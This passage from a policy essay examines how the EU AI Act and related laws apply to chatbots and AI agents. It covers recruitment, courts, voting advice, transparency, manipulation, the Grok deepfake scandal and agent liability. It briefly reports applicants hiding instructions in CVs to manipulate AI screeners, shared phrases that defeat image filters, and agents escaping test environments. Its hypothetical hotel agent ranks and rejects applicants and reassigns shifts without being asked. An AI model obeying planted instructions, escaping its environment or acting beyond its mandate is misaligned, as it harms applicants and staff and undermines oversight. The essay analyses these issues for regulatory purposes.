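Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude by the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Its report on usage from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026) draws on a million conversations from the chatbot and the interface that lets other companies build on Claude. Coding was the largest use at 35%, according to The Decoder, and the ten most common tasks made up 19% of the chatbot's traffic, down from 24% three months earlier. Use is therefore spreading over more tasks, which makes each one harder to track.

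Occupational task labels are closer to Annex III than OpenAI's topics are, because they can identify tasks such as reviewing job applications. But the same label covers both a recruiter and an applicant who wants to know how a recruiter would read her CV. In an earlier report, using data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) also measured whether people used Claude for work, education or personal purposes and how much autonomy they gave it. Combining these measures with the task labels would give a better estimate of high-risk use, but not a legal classification.

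Counting a rare use automatically is also error-prone. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that its classifier for separating work, coursework and personal use did well on 194 conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier for what users were trying to do had a kappa of only 0.55, and just 35% of the conversations it marked as self-expression belonged in that category.

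The problem could be worse for Annex III uses. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are high-risk uses, and a classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,099 conversations, 999 of them wrongly. Someone would have to check the flagged conversations by hand, which raises privacy problems when they contain other people's CVs or medical details.

### What employers report

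The European Central Bank surveyed 5,000 firms in 2025. Two-thirds said their employees used AI, and the share was 60% among firms with fewer than ten employees. Only a quarter of all firms surveyed invested in AI, which suggests that many rely on ready-made online tools. Much of what their staff do with these tools may be unrelated to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

Surveys of recruiters come closer to measuring high-risk use. RTÉ's *Nearly 8 in 10 employers using AI in recruitment* describes research by the hiring platform IrishJobs, which found that nearly eight in ten Irish employers use AI in recruitment, up 50 percentage points in a year. Employers most often used it to write and publish job advertisements, and next most often to review applications. The job board CV-Library surveyed 424 recruiters and employers in the UK, which is outside the EU but has a similar market for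 these tools. IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) reports that 83% used AI to speed up hiring and 35% said it made them miss strong candidates.

Both surveys come from companies in the recruitment business, so their respondents may use more hiring technology than the average employer. A recruiter who reports using AI may mean either ChatGPT or a CV filter in specialised software, and the difference greatly affects who has duties under the Act.

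In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes two uses of AI in hiring. Many organisations run applicant tracking systems, which increasingly screen CVs and can reject people before anyone has read their application. Some organisations also upload CVs to public language models, for instance to generate interview questions about a candidate, and the authority criticises this mainly on privacy grounds. Writing interview questions might count as exempt preparatory work under the AI Act, but the exemption would be harder to claim if the chatbot also assessed the candidate's weaknesses.

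The authority says there is only limited public information on which organisations use which recruitment systems. Based on the surveys, some employers probably already use general assistants to rank applicants, but the surveys do not support a more precise estimate. So many people apply for jobs that even a small share of recruitment done this way would affect many of them.

### Judges who used ChatGPT

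In a June 2024 ruling on a property dispute, a Dutch judge cited ChatGPT's estimates of how long solar panels last and what electricity costs. CMS (2025) calls this the first officially documented use of AI in a Dutch ruling, but a court spokesperson said judges may have used it before without saying so. *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that technology and legal experts doubted that the judge's use of ChatGPT was responsible.

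A Spanish judge used ChatGPT to draft a judgment. Spain's General Council of the Judiciary fined the judge €1,000, according to OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026). The rule it applied concerns the improper disclosure of case information and does not mention AI. The case came to light because the judge had left queries to ChatGPT in the text, according to Zol FM. An instruction in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), Spain's official gazette, now limits judges to AI systems that the Council or the competent administration provides.

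Annex III covers AI meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Drafting a judgment fits this well. Looking up the lifespan of solar panels for a ruling is borderline, because it is factual research but could also count as a narrow preparatory task. Neither use by itself makes ChatGPT high-risk, since that classification depends on what OpenAI intends the system to be used for.

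The Dutch judge disclosed using a chatbot, and the Spanish judge apparently revealed it by accident. If either had deleted a few lines, the parties would have had no obvious way to discover that a chatbot had contributed to the ruling. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots contribute to rulings.

### What the provider can see

A provider that hosts its own chatbot can spot such uses much more easily than a court or regulator can. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) introduced a classifier that labels what Claude produces in each conversation. A similar classifier could look for ranked lists of applicants or draft judgments. It would make errors, but a provider could estimate the error rate by checking a sample, and would not need to identify every user.

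Providers see less of how their model is used when another company builds a product on it. They may see the requests but not how the product presents the answers or whether a person reviews them.

Even good data on high-risk uses would have little effect on classification, because the test in the draft guidelines does not depend on actual use. The Act also does not require providers of systems outside the high-risk class to count these uses. A provider might prefer not to count them, because a record of widespread use in recruitment could be used against it in a dispute over whether it had genuinely excluded that use.

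### Chatbots as voting advisers

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tested how well chatbots gave voting advice. It used statements from two voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build fictional voter profiles that each matched one party's positions. It then asked the chatbots for the top three parties for each profile. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, using 200 profiles per party.

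Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. With equal numbers of profiles for each of the fifteen parties then in parliament, these two should have come first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended some parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

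The authority calls this a vacuum cleaner effect, in which one party on each side absorbs most of the voters near it. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick the party that seems the safe option for a given side, and may fail to distinguish between parties with similar views.

Each test profile followed one party, whereas real voters hold more mixed views and can ask follow-up questions. The comparison also favours StemWijzer and Kieskompas, since the profiles came from their own statements, and providers have since replaced their models. Still, the errors were large and consistently in one direction, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Danish researchers later found that chatbots in Denmark also favoured certain parties, according to a University of Copenhagen news release about their analysis, *Researchers*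 (2026).

The number of people who take such advice is less certain. In a Dutch panel survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for political advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of older people. These are stated intentions, and "political advice" may include explaining a party's tax plans as well as recommending whom to vote for.

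The authority thinks AI systems that give voting advice should meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A chatbot that names a party when a user asks for advice can clearly affect that user's vote. But a provider could argue that helping voters find the party closest to their own views is not an attempt to influence them. The authority itself describes StemWijzer and Kieskompas as offering information, not voting advice. If the provider's argument is right, Annex III would cover a campaign's persuasion bot but might not cover a balanced AI voting aid.

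General chatbots raise a second difficulty, because their providers may not intend them for elections. A provider that consistently excluded voting advice would avoid the high-risk duties. Those duties might then apply to nobody, because a voter who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer.

A website built only for voting advice is easier to classify. Several appeared before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, and they reportedly gave false information and recommended parties that were not standing. One, keus.nl, ran on Claude. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the Dutch interior minister told parliament that AI used to influence people's votes is high-risk under the Act. The minister had no figures on how many people used these sites, and said no Dutch body had the power to act against voting aids that gave unreliable information. The operator of keus.nl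 took it offline voluntarily.

Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help make improvised weapons. This may be hard, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes in its February 2026 report that the measures providers had already announced against voting advice often did not work.

### Language models as recruiters

Recruitment audits usually test whether a model treats similar applicants differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts a method for detecting discrimination by real employers, in which researchers compare responses to equivalent applications that differ in signals such as the applicant's name. It tested 14 models for racial bias and 13 for gender bias, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model.

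Older models tended to favour white applicants, but every model from 2024 onwards showed either no significant racial gap or a preference for Black applicants of between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points. The largest gap amounts to about 30 extra positive responses per 1,000 applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas the newer models favoured women or showed no gap.

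So the results of a bias test on one model may not hold for its successor. If an employer added an instruction to counteract a preference for men, that instruction might worsen the bias after an update. This is a particular problem for the warehouse company, whose vendor can replace the model without asking. The results also concern American racial categories, and a model with no gap between Black and white applicants could still disadvantage people with Turkish or Romani names.

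A system can also treat racial groups equally and still be inaccurate. A program that picked applicants at random would show no racial gap in a large enough test, but it would be useless for finding a warehouse manager. A bias audit therefore covers only part of what the provider of a high-risk system would have to show.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general models with a purpose-built one on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The purpose-built model scored 0.85 for accuracy, against 0.77 for the general models. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good match above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

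The paper measures fairness by dividing the selection rate of the least selected racial group by that of the most selected one, so 1 means equal rates. The purpose-built model scored 0.957. The best general model scored 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold below which US regulators often treat a ratio as a warning sign.

However, the purpose-built model belongs to Eightfold, the recruitment software company whose staff wrote the paper. They had an interest in the result and knew the data and the task well. The finding is plausible, because a model trained to match candidates to jobs ought to have an advantage, but it needs independent replication with current models. It is also hard to compare with other audits, because researchers measure bias in different ways. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines ChatGPT as a hiring manager, proposes another definition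 of bias.

Specialised tools also have problems. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recalls that Amazon trained a recruitment tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and the tool learned to prefer male candidates. The authority also tested a commercial assessment tool on three fictional applicants for a sales job. One applicant received a five-page report with an above-average score for cognitive skills. The employer received 26 pages on the same person, including a profile score of 53%, and a ranking of all the applicants with no margin of error. The employer could not work out how the tool had arrived at the score.

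Applicants can manipulate both kinds of tool. Some hide instructions in white text on their CVs telling the AI to rank them first, and the authority reports that people who did this noticed many more interview invitations. The provider of a high-risk recruitment tool would have to consider such attacks under the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but a manager who pastes CVs into a general chatbot probably won't consider them.

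None of these results carries over directly to credit scoring, grading or benefits. A model that ranks CVs well may still misapply an income threshold, and one that grades English essays fairly may grade Polish essays poorly. The hiring studies also cannot show how much the high-risk requirements improve a product, because providers do not have to meet them yet. For now, an employer that chooses a specialised recruitment tool over ChatGPT gets software made for hiring, but it may not meet the Act's standards.

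## Which rules bind a chatbot that is not high-risk?

A provider that excludes every Annex III use from its chatbot avoids the high-risk duties but not the rest of the AI Act. It must still tell people they are talking to a machine, mark the content the chatbot generates and avoid the banned practices. These rules matter a lot because Annex III mostly covers decisions that organisations make about people. It does not cover a lonely man talking to a chatbot every night, a teenager asking it about suicide or a patient taking the dose it suggests.

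Florida sued OpenAI over such conversations in June 2026, and eight more US states did so in October, Tech Policy Press reported. The eight states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups. The states' claims are made under American law, but people in the EU use ChatGPT too, and the Act has to address the same kinds of harm.

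### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The dispute over intended purpose hardly affects this duty, because a general chatbot is plainly intended for conversation, whatever the subject. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty applies to general-purpose systems.

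Providers can choose the form of the notice, but a line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a label such as "assistant" or a remark that the system "uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders where the risk is greater, for example when a chatbot acts as a companion, gives health advice, or talks to children or people in distress. The chatbot must also say that it is an AI whenever a user asks what it is or seems unsure.

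No notice is necessary if it is obvious that users are dealing with an AI system. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, so a chatbot open to the general public can hardly ever rely on it, because its users may include children and other vulnerable people. ChatGPT therefore needs a notice even though most of its users know what it is. An assistant that only trained staff can use may go without one. In the earlier warehouse company example, the HR manager might see no notice, and the 200 applicants would get none under Article 50(1) either, because they never talk to the assistant.

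The guidelines go further for AI agents. An agent that emails a restaurant to book a table should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If the provider cannot tell in advance whom the agent will contact, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This guidance is sensible, but Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are dealing with AI, so a provider could contest having to disclose whom the agent is acting for.

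### Marking and labelling what a chatbot generates

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to offer a way to detect the marks. The marks and the detection method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Under the guidelines, source code, single words and messages between agents that no person sees do not need marks. Systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

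Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that people could take for real. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. But according to the European Commission, someone who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media in a personal capacity has no duty to label it. The only safeguard the Act then offers viewers is the provider's mark, which helps them only if they suspect the content and check it with a detection tool.

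A voluntary code published in June 2026 sets out how to comply with the duties to mark and label. Providers who follow it generally use several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This helps because a single layer can fail, as when a screenshot strips out a file's metadata. By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, is not among them. That breaks no rule, but xAI must demonstrate compliance in some other way and may get more requests for information. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

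### Manipulation and exploitation

Two of the Act's bans deal with harmful influence on people's behaviour. They apply to every AI system, whatever its risk tier. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to show four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
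3. The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system's objective or effect must again be to distort behaviour materially, and this must cause or be likely to cause significant harm. An authority does not have to identify a manipulative technique.

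Neither ban requires an intention to cause harm. The 2021 proposal required an intention to distort behaviour, but the final Act also covers unintended distortion. However, point (a) still contains the word "purposefully", which makes it hard to apply to most of what goes wrong in conversations with chatbots.

Emotional dependence is the most promising case for a regulator. A companion app might tell its user how lonely it will be whenever he says goodnight, because the developer found that such replies keep people talking. That is a purposeful technique, and it plausibly makes him stay when he would have left. Significant harm is harder to prove, because dependence builds up over months and a man who withdraws from his friends during that time may have had other reasons. The regulator can turn to point (b) if the user is 13, but that point may not help if he is a lonely adult, because loneliness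 is not on the list of vulnerabilities. A court could treat loneliness as part of his social situation, but the examples in the Act's recitals are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

A general chatbot is less likely than a companion app to be designed to give such replies. Its provider may still gain from long conversations, and OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to bring advertising to ChatGPT strengthens the incentive to prolong them. But a regulator would need evidence of what the company built, because an incentive to use a technique does not show that the company used it.

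When a chatbot encourages self-harm, the harm is easier to identify than the technique. Over several weeks, a chatbot might agree more and more readily with a suicidal woman that nobody would miss her. The provider would call this a malfunction that it had tried to prevent. The regulator could answer that the provider trained the chatbot to please its users, knew that this made it too agreeable and released it anyway. That argument stretches the word "purposefully" and would probably succeed only if internal documents showed that the company had rejected a known fix because it wanted to keep people talking. Point (b) does not contain the word "purposefully", and long-term depression may count as a disability, but "exploit" suggests more than failing to notice a vulnerability.

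Bad health advice falls almost entirely outside both bans, because a chatbot that confuses two drugs is not manipulating anyone. Medical device law would probably not help the patient either, unless the provider had promoted the chatbot for medical use. The AI Act then gives the patient only a notice that the advice came from a machine, and perhaps a reminder.

### Do other laws fill the gap?

Critics can fairly say that many victims never mistake the chatbot for a person, which is the mistake a notice corrects. The man with the companion app knows that it is software and talks to it anyway. A patient may even trust an answer more because a computer gave it. The notice works well against impersonation and fraud, where the harm depends on someone believing that they are dealing with a person, but it does much less to prevent dependence on a chatbot or harm from advice to take the wrong dose.

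Defenders of the Act reply that it is only one of several laws that apply to chatbots. The most important other one is now the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that it had 159 million monthly users in the EU. The threshold for designation is 45 million. The Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

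OpenAI must comply by January 2027, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes. It will then have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Under the DSA, these risks include harm to minors, public health, elections, and users' physical and mental well-being. They cover all three harms discussed above and the one-sided voting advice that the Dutch data protection authority found. The duty applies whether or not OpenAI intended any of these uses.

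It is less certain how much of ChatGPT the risk assessment has to cover. OpenAI could argue that a search engine's duties apply only to searches, and that a conversation about loneliness is not a search in any ordinary sense. But the Commission classified the chatbot itself as the search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Dependence is also a risk of how the chatbot works as a whole. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

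The DSA's main limitation is that its threshold is based on size. A companion app with two million EU users would be far below it, although the app may carry a greater risk of dependence than ChatGPT.

Product liability law has no such threshold. A new directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI as products. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, and injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Whether a product is defective depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable use, so a provider could not avoid liability just by excluding that use in its terms. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although courts can presume some of this in technically complex cases. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive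 to harmonise rules on the burden of proof, but DLA Piper reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 and has not replaced it.

Claims over bad advice face an additional obstacle. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's provider would certainly cite that case. The patient could answer that a newspaper is only paper with someone's advice printed on it, whereas a chatbot's function is to produce answers, so a wrong answer is a fault in how the product works. The patient's argument seems better, particularly now that software counts as a product, but the new directive's recitals also exclude mere information from what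 counts as a product.

Consumer law prohibits traders from misleading people about a product's main characteristics, and the Commission notes that this applies even when the user is obviously talking to an AI. Consumer law is better suited to a companion app that pressures people into renewing a subscription than to a free chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that may deal with addictive design. Data protection law can help when a chatbot collects intimate details without a proper legal basis. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective age checks. But a chatbot could handle personal data properly and still make someone dependent on it.

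So the reply is only partly right. Someone who has suffered harm may well have a claim, and the largest services have to look for risks in advance. For smaller services, these laws contain nothing like the high-risk requirements, which make the provider of a CV-ranking tool test its accuracy and plan for foreseeable misuse before selling it. A companion app for teenagers can go on sale without any such assessment. There is a case for changing this cautiously, since some people benefit from talking to chatbots, and rules that made providers cut off every user in distress could also do harm. But a notice does little to protect the people most at risk.

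### The Grok affair and the ban on intimate images

Lawmakers have closed one gap of this kind. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could have Grok edit a photograph of a real person to show them undressed. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how users did this with ordinary photos posted online. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors a week into January.

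The AI Act as it then stood gave little protection to the people in these pictures. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, none of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III resembles altering a photograph to undress a stranger, and the bans on manipulation protect only people whose behaviour a system distorts. The duty to mark generated images had not started, and a watermark would not have helped much, because a schoolgirl whose classmates pass round a fake nude picture of her suffers even if software can detect that it is fake.

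The AI Omnibus therefore added the Act's ninth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material.

A typical "nudification" app breaks the ban because its intended purpose is to generate such material. A general-purpose system without that purpose breaks it if two conditions both hold:

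- The system's design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Recital 12 of the EU's amending regulation gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That is more lenient than the article itself, which refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A provider whose filter stops 99% of attempts would rely on the recital, but a regulator could point out that 10,000 of every million attempts would still succeed.

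The table applies the test to an imaginary image editor.

| The image editor | Does its provider break the ban? |
| --- | --- |
| The provider advertises it for undressing people in photos without their consent | Yes, because of its intended purpose |
| It is a general editor with no filters, and a simple request produces a nude of a real person | Yes |
| It has state-of-the-art filters, one user gets past them after many attempts, and the provider fixes the weakness | Probably not |
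| It has the same filters, users share a phrase that defeats them, and the provider ignores reports | Probably yes |
| A user downloads it and retrains it to remove the safeguards | Probably not, if the retraining counts as significant technical modification |

Grok as it worked in January 2026 would very probably fail this test. Users needed only a photo and a few words, the results were reproducible, and after the first reports they were foreseeable. The provider's statements about Grok's purpose would make no difference. To pass, the provider would have to change the product, whereas a provider can avoid high-risk classification just by excluding a use in its materials.

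The ban is less strict for deployers, who break it only if they use a system for the purpose of generating such material. An advertising agency that gets a nude image by accident therefore does not break it. Someone who makes fake nudes of a neighbour for private reasons is not a deployer, so only criminal law and private claims apply to him. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a directive that would make it a crime to design, possess or distribute AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material. That offence depends on intent, so it would not replace the Act's broader rule for general-purpose systems.

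Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more regulation of AI or just better enforcement. The DSA already required X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped prevent the scandal. The Commission's investigation of the scandal under the DSA is a test of that law. But the DSA's risk duties would not have applied to a small company with the same image tool, whereas the new ban covers small companies too.

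Enforcement has begun slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). A few days is too little time to judge the ban. It may well work better against general-purpose chatbots than against nudification sites, because a site's anonymous operator can move it to another address, while a company with large sales in Europe has to take seriously a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

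## Can the tiers classify an agent that chooses its own actions?

The European Commission's preliminary view is that the Act's existing rules cover AI agents, which would place them in the same tiers as other AI systems. The Commission considers the bans on manipulation and exploitation particularly relevant to agents, and says that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design. The AI Office has also issued a tender for help evaluating agents' safety and security. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts have begun to question how far regulators' powers extend, after agents at several companies got out of their test environments.

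The tiers are hard to apply to an agent because a provider sets a system's intended purpose before selling it, but the agent chooses its next step during a task.

### One agent or several systems?

Many agents consist of several AI systems that pass work to each other. In a recruitment agent, one system might extract facts from CVs, another score the applicants, and a third write the emails. The provider could claim that the first system only performs a narrow procedural task, which Article 6(3) exempts.

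The European Commission rejects this approach in paragraph 75 of its draft guidelines. If the parts have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual, they count as one system, and exemptions for single parts no longer apply. This includes agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the individual case. For example, a tool that books the interview room could be exempt, but not one that calculates each applicant's years of experience, because the score depends on that figure.

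Paragraph 75 applies to systems, not models, and only where the parts serve a high-risk purpose together. A CV-ranking tool and a travel-booking tool do not become one system just because they run on the same model. Bisconti and colleagues therefore go too far when they think this guidance could make all general-purpose models high-risk.

So paragraph 75 stops a provider from splitting a known high-risk purpose into parts that look harmless, but it helps little if nobody had such a purpose when the task began.

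### The staffing problem

Suppose that in 2028, when the Annex III duties apply, a hotel subscribes to the imaginary office agent from earlier, which a small software company built on another developer's model. Three receptionists are off sick, so the manager types "sort out the staffing problem", expecting a list of temp agencies. Instead, the agent searches her files, finds forty applications for a receptionist's job and ranks them. It invites four applicants to interviews, rejects the other thirty-six and rewrites next week's rota.

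| What the agent does | Is this an Annex III use? |
| --- | --- |
| Reads the manager's mail to find out who is absent | No |
| Ranks the applications | Yes, evaluating candidates |
| Sends the invitations and rejections | Yes, as part of the selection |
| Gives the open shifts to whoever is free | Probably not |
| Takes shifts away from people who are often late | Yes, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour |

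The manager sees only the finished rota, so she may not know which of the last two things the agent did.

Whether the agent is high-risk depends on what the software company intended it to do. If the company sells it for "any office task" and excludes no uses, the agent is high-risk from the day of sale under the Commission's draft test. That broad purpose already includes the ranking, even though the ranking came up partway through a task. The software company is the provider and the hotel is a deployer.

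The case is harder when the software company has excluded recruitment and staff management as uses in all its materials. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's foundational flaw, because agents generate paths to their goals that nobody programmed. Under Article 25, the hotel becomes the provider if it modifies the agent's purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk. But the hotel manager, unlike the HR manager at the warehouse company, never asked for a ranking. The agent cannot have legal duties, so quite possibly nobody has the provider's duties.

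A regulator could argue that the hotel is responsible because the manager gave an open-ended instruction to an agent that could read job applications and send mail, and a company uses its software under its own authority even when it doesn't foresee every step. Under data protection law, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Spanish data protection authority's February 2026 guidance treats an organisation that deploys an agent and decides why it processes personal data as responsible even when the agent acts autonomously. The AI Act has no equally clear rule for a provider's duties.

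The regulator could also pursue the software company. A chatbot ranks applicants only when someone asks it to, so its provider can blame the customer for ignoring an exclusion. Here the product took the excluded step without being asked. That seems a fair reason to hold the company responsible, but Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the provider's own materials, and these all exclude recruitment. The regulator would have to find a contradiction in those materials, which include the technical documentation. If that documentation described a tool for comparing candidates, it would be good evidence.

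The software company could avoid most of this trouble by making the agent ask for the manager's approval before it assesses a person. If she approved the ranking, she would have chosen the high-risk use, and the hotel would be in much the same position as a company that asks a chatbot for a ranking. If she refused, there would be no high-risk use.

### Tools that someone adds after the sale

What an agent can do depends largely on what people connect it to. An agent with access only to a calendar can do little more than summarise meetings and book new ones. Given personnel files and outgoing mail, the same agent could affect people's jobs, although its model has not changed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks often appear when it gets new tools or permissions, which may have little to do with its stated purpose. When this happens, the risk rises without any change in the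 legal duties.

The legal effect may depend on who adds the tool. If the software company offers a connector to recruitment software, the connector's description is evidence that the company intends the agent for recruitment. If the hotel connects its own database of applicants, the hotel may have modified the agent's purpose. The separate rule on substantial modification does not apply in that case, because it makes someone a provider only if the system was already high-risk.

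*Mind The Gap* goes further and argues that the Act's division between providers and deployers collapses. Its example is a company that takes a model with downloadable weights, adds software that lets the model act in a loop, and connects it to a live database. Under the Act, however, that company is both provider and deployer, because it has built an AI system and put it into service for its own use. Holding both roles may be a heavy burden, but it is clear that the company holds them. The roles are much less clear for an office manager who ticks a box to connect another data source without knowing that this could change the agent's legal status.

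*AI Agents Under EU Law* says that companies selling general agent platforms can either exclude uses such as employment, credit and healthcare, both by contract and technically, or build for the most demanding tier they can foresee. Technical exclusion is more practical for agents than for chatbots, because a company can decline to connect its agent to recruitment databases but can't easily stop a chatbot from ranking CVs that someone pastes in. Even without that connection, an agent may find the same kind of data elsewhere, as the hotel's agent did when it found the applications in an ordinary folder.

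### Agents that several firms build together

At least four firms are involved in the hotel's new rota: the model's developer, the software company, the maker of the rota software and the hotel. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant sees all the risks. They point out that the firms that make an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which relies mainly on contracts to make these firms share information.

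Suppose the rota software returns an old list of absences, and the agent puts a woman who is recovering from surgery on three night shifts. If she collapses at work, the provider of a high-risk agent may have to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Even a likely link may be hard to establish, because each firm holds only some of the records. The fault might lie with the list, the agent's failure to check it, or the hotel's decision to let the agent publish rotas without approval.

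Oueslati and Staes-Polet's report *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), written for the non-profit The Future Society, proposes dividing the work among these firms. It groups the necessary measures into risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft report, Staes-Polet (2025) explains how risk assessment would be divided. Model providers map the general ways harm could arise, system providers work out more specific scenarios, and deployers have a much simpler task, closer to filling in a form. Model providers have particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and money. Staes-Polet considers it an open question when agents count as high-risk, but expects many high-risk uses.

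This division works well for problems that start in the model, such as a tendency to act without asking. It works less well for the hotel, because the model's developer cannot know that the manager keeps job applications next to the invoices. In a later paper, Oueslati, Gardhouse and Kolt accept that model providers cannot fully anticipate what happens when someone combines their model with particular tools in a particular workplace. They conclude that risk management has to continue during use, which would require the deployer to do more than fill in a form.

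*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Nugteren) distinguishes agents that work together under one provider's control from agents that interact across company boundaries. Paragraph 75 fits agents under one provider well. But suppose the hotel's agent asks a temp agency's agent for two receptionists, and the two agents decide together who gets the work. Paragraph 75 suggests treating them as one system, because their joint output decides something important about a person. But no company assembled that system, and paragraph 75 does not specify who its provider would be.

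### When does an agent become a new system?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose.

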